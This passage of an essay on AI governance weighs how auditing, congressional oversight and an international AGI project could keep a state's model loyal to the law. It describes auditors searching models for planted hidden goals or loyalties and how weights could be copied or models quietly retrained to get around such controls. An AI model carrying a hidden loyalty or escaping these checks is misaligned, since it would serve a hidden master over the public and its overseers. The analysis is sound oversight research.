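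An audit's success depends heavily on what the auditors can access. *Conflict of Interest*, by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, describes an earlier experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. The auditors who could examine the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. In a secret government project, an outside auditor would need a clearance from the executive branch to see the weights or the data.

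The agencies now in a position to test models for the government all belong to the executive branch, which would also have a conflict of interest. Dillingham and colleagues argue that officials have every reason to check whether a model is loyal to China or to an AI company, but not whether it is loyal to the officials themselves. They propose a technical team under Congress, in an existing agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995. The team would test whether models were loyal to the law above any official, and report to Congress and, where possible, the public.

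Putting the team under Congress would remove the conflict, but the team could then publish a warning and probably could not veto a model, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress cannot give the job of executing the law to an official it can remove. Dillingham and colleagues want independent researchers to audit commercial models, since many officials use the same ones as the public, but those audits would not cover a model that only the government has.

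A clean audit is also weak evidence until auditors have shown that they can find the kind of loyalty they are looking for. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which private security companies try to corrupt leading models. If auditors then searched those models without knowing what was in them, Congress would learn how often auditors find planted loyalties. If they found only one in five, Congress would know not to rely on a clean audit.

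### An international project

A president can dismiss American commissioners but not foreign governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that democracies build AGI together through a project modeled on Intelsat, which countries formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because they are essential to making advanced chips. Members would ban training leading models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the work.

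Countries would vote in proportion to the shares they owned, while companies could own shares but not vote. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that agreed not to train such models on their own, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone and block anything else. Forethought admits that leaving out most of humanity is unjust, but doubts that the United States would accept less influence.

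The proposal would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) to change the fundamentals of the model specification. It also suggests that the specification include a rule that the system should not be loyal to any single country or person.

However, the draft treaty attached to the proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes to rewrite the specification, without the founders' separate consent. If shares that are unsold or owned by companies carry no votes, only 77 percent of the shares would count at the start. The American 52 percent would then be 67.5 percent of the votes, just over two-thirds, and the United States could rewrite the specification alone until other countries had bought slightly more than 1 percent of the project. A treaty would need to require the founders' separate consent to give America's partners any reliable say.

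The partners would also have physical safeguards, meant to stop the United States from taking over once AGI exists. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders could shut down the data centers with switches. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them without the consent of six governments. These safeguards would be weakest while the system was running in an American data center, because the computers would need usable weights and someone there might copy them.

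The United States might not agree to any of this. A footnote in another version of the text, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, says the country is unlikely to accept the shared switches and suggests that each founder could instead destroy only its own chips. Its author has also become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to produce well-behaved AI.

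Bostrom would keep governments from owning the project. Under his plan, the US government would regulate widely held AI companies but promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalize them. The companies could put data centers in several countries to make seizure harder. The plan would keep the president from writing the specification, but a company's leaders would write it instead, and a later Congress could undo the promise.

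### How many people would have to agree

The figures below show how many people would have to agree before a president could remove the refusal rule. They are an original calculation from the rules described above, since none of these proposals includes such a count. They assume that Congress has given the expert board authority over the specification, which Hastings-Woodhouse does not propose, and that the board needs four votes out of five. Under current law, the president needs nobody else's formal consent.

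| Design | Who else must agree if the president can't dismiss members at will | Who else must agree if the president can | Who must know beforehand | Who can remove those who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert board with authority over the specification | Four of five members | One member, if the law counts only sitting members; four, if it requires four votes | The five board members | The president |
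| Commission with a joint committee and a published specification | Three of five commissioners | One commissioner, if the law counts only sitting members; three, if it requires three votes | Five commissioners and 18 members of Congress, then the public | The president |
| Law-following AI under a statute, with a panel of judges | To repeal the rule, 218 representatives and usually 60 senators; to narrow it, two of three judges | The same, unless the president's reading of the law binds the system; then nobody | For a repeal, the public; for a new reading, at least the three judges | Voters, for members of Congress; Congress, for judges |
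| International project | At least five other governments; possibly none under the draft treaty | The same | At least the nine founding governments | Each country's voters or parliament |

The June 2026 ruling on removals weakens the board and the commission most. Before it, a four-vote requirement and a limit of three members per party would have forced a president to win over at least one member from outside the president's party. Now the president can dismiss members who disagree instead.

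Congress could partly fix this by requiring a fixed number of votes in favor, however many members remain. If a president dismissed two of five members and the law still required four votes, nobody could change the specification until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement. Any change would then, in effect, also need the Senate majority's agreement. The National Labor Relations Board, for example, needs three members to decide cases, and it had too few for most of 2025 after President Trump dismissed one that January. An AGI board with too few members to act would leave the refusal rule in place, but it also couldn't approve urgent repairs.

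The numbers don't fully measure how hard it would be to get consent. A president might find it easier to persuade four appointees than two judges, because judges serve for life and the president could not choose which ones sat on a random panel. But judges can rule only if somebody brings them a dispute, and people under secret surveillance might never know they had one. The commission needs only three votes, but the public and 18 members of Congress would learn of the change before it took effect.

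The table also counts only the official route. A president who could not change the specification might ask a few engineers to retrain a copy of the model, and only those engineers would have to agree. To prevent this, Congress would have to apply the rules to every copy and every new model, and give outside inspectors access to the project's computer logs. In the international project, the engineers would also need an unlocked copy of the weights. Six governments would have to approve that, unless someone took a copy from a running system.
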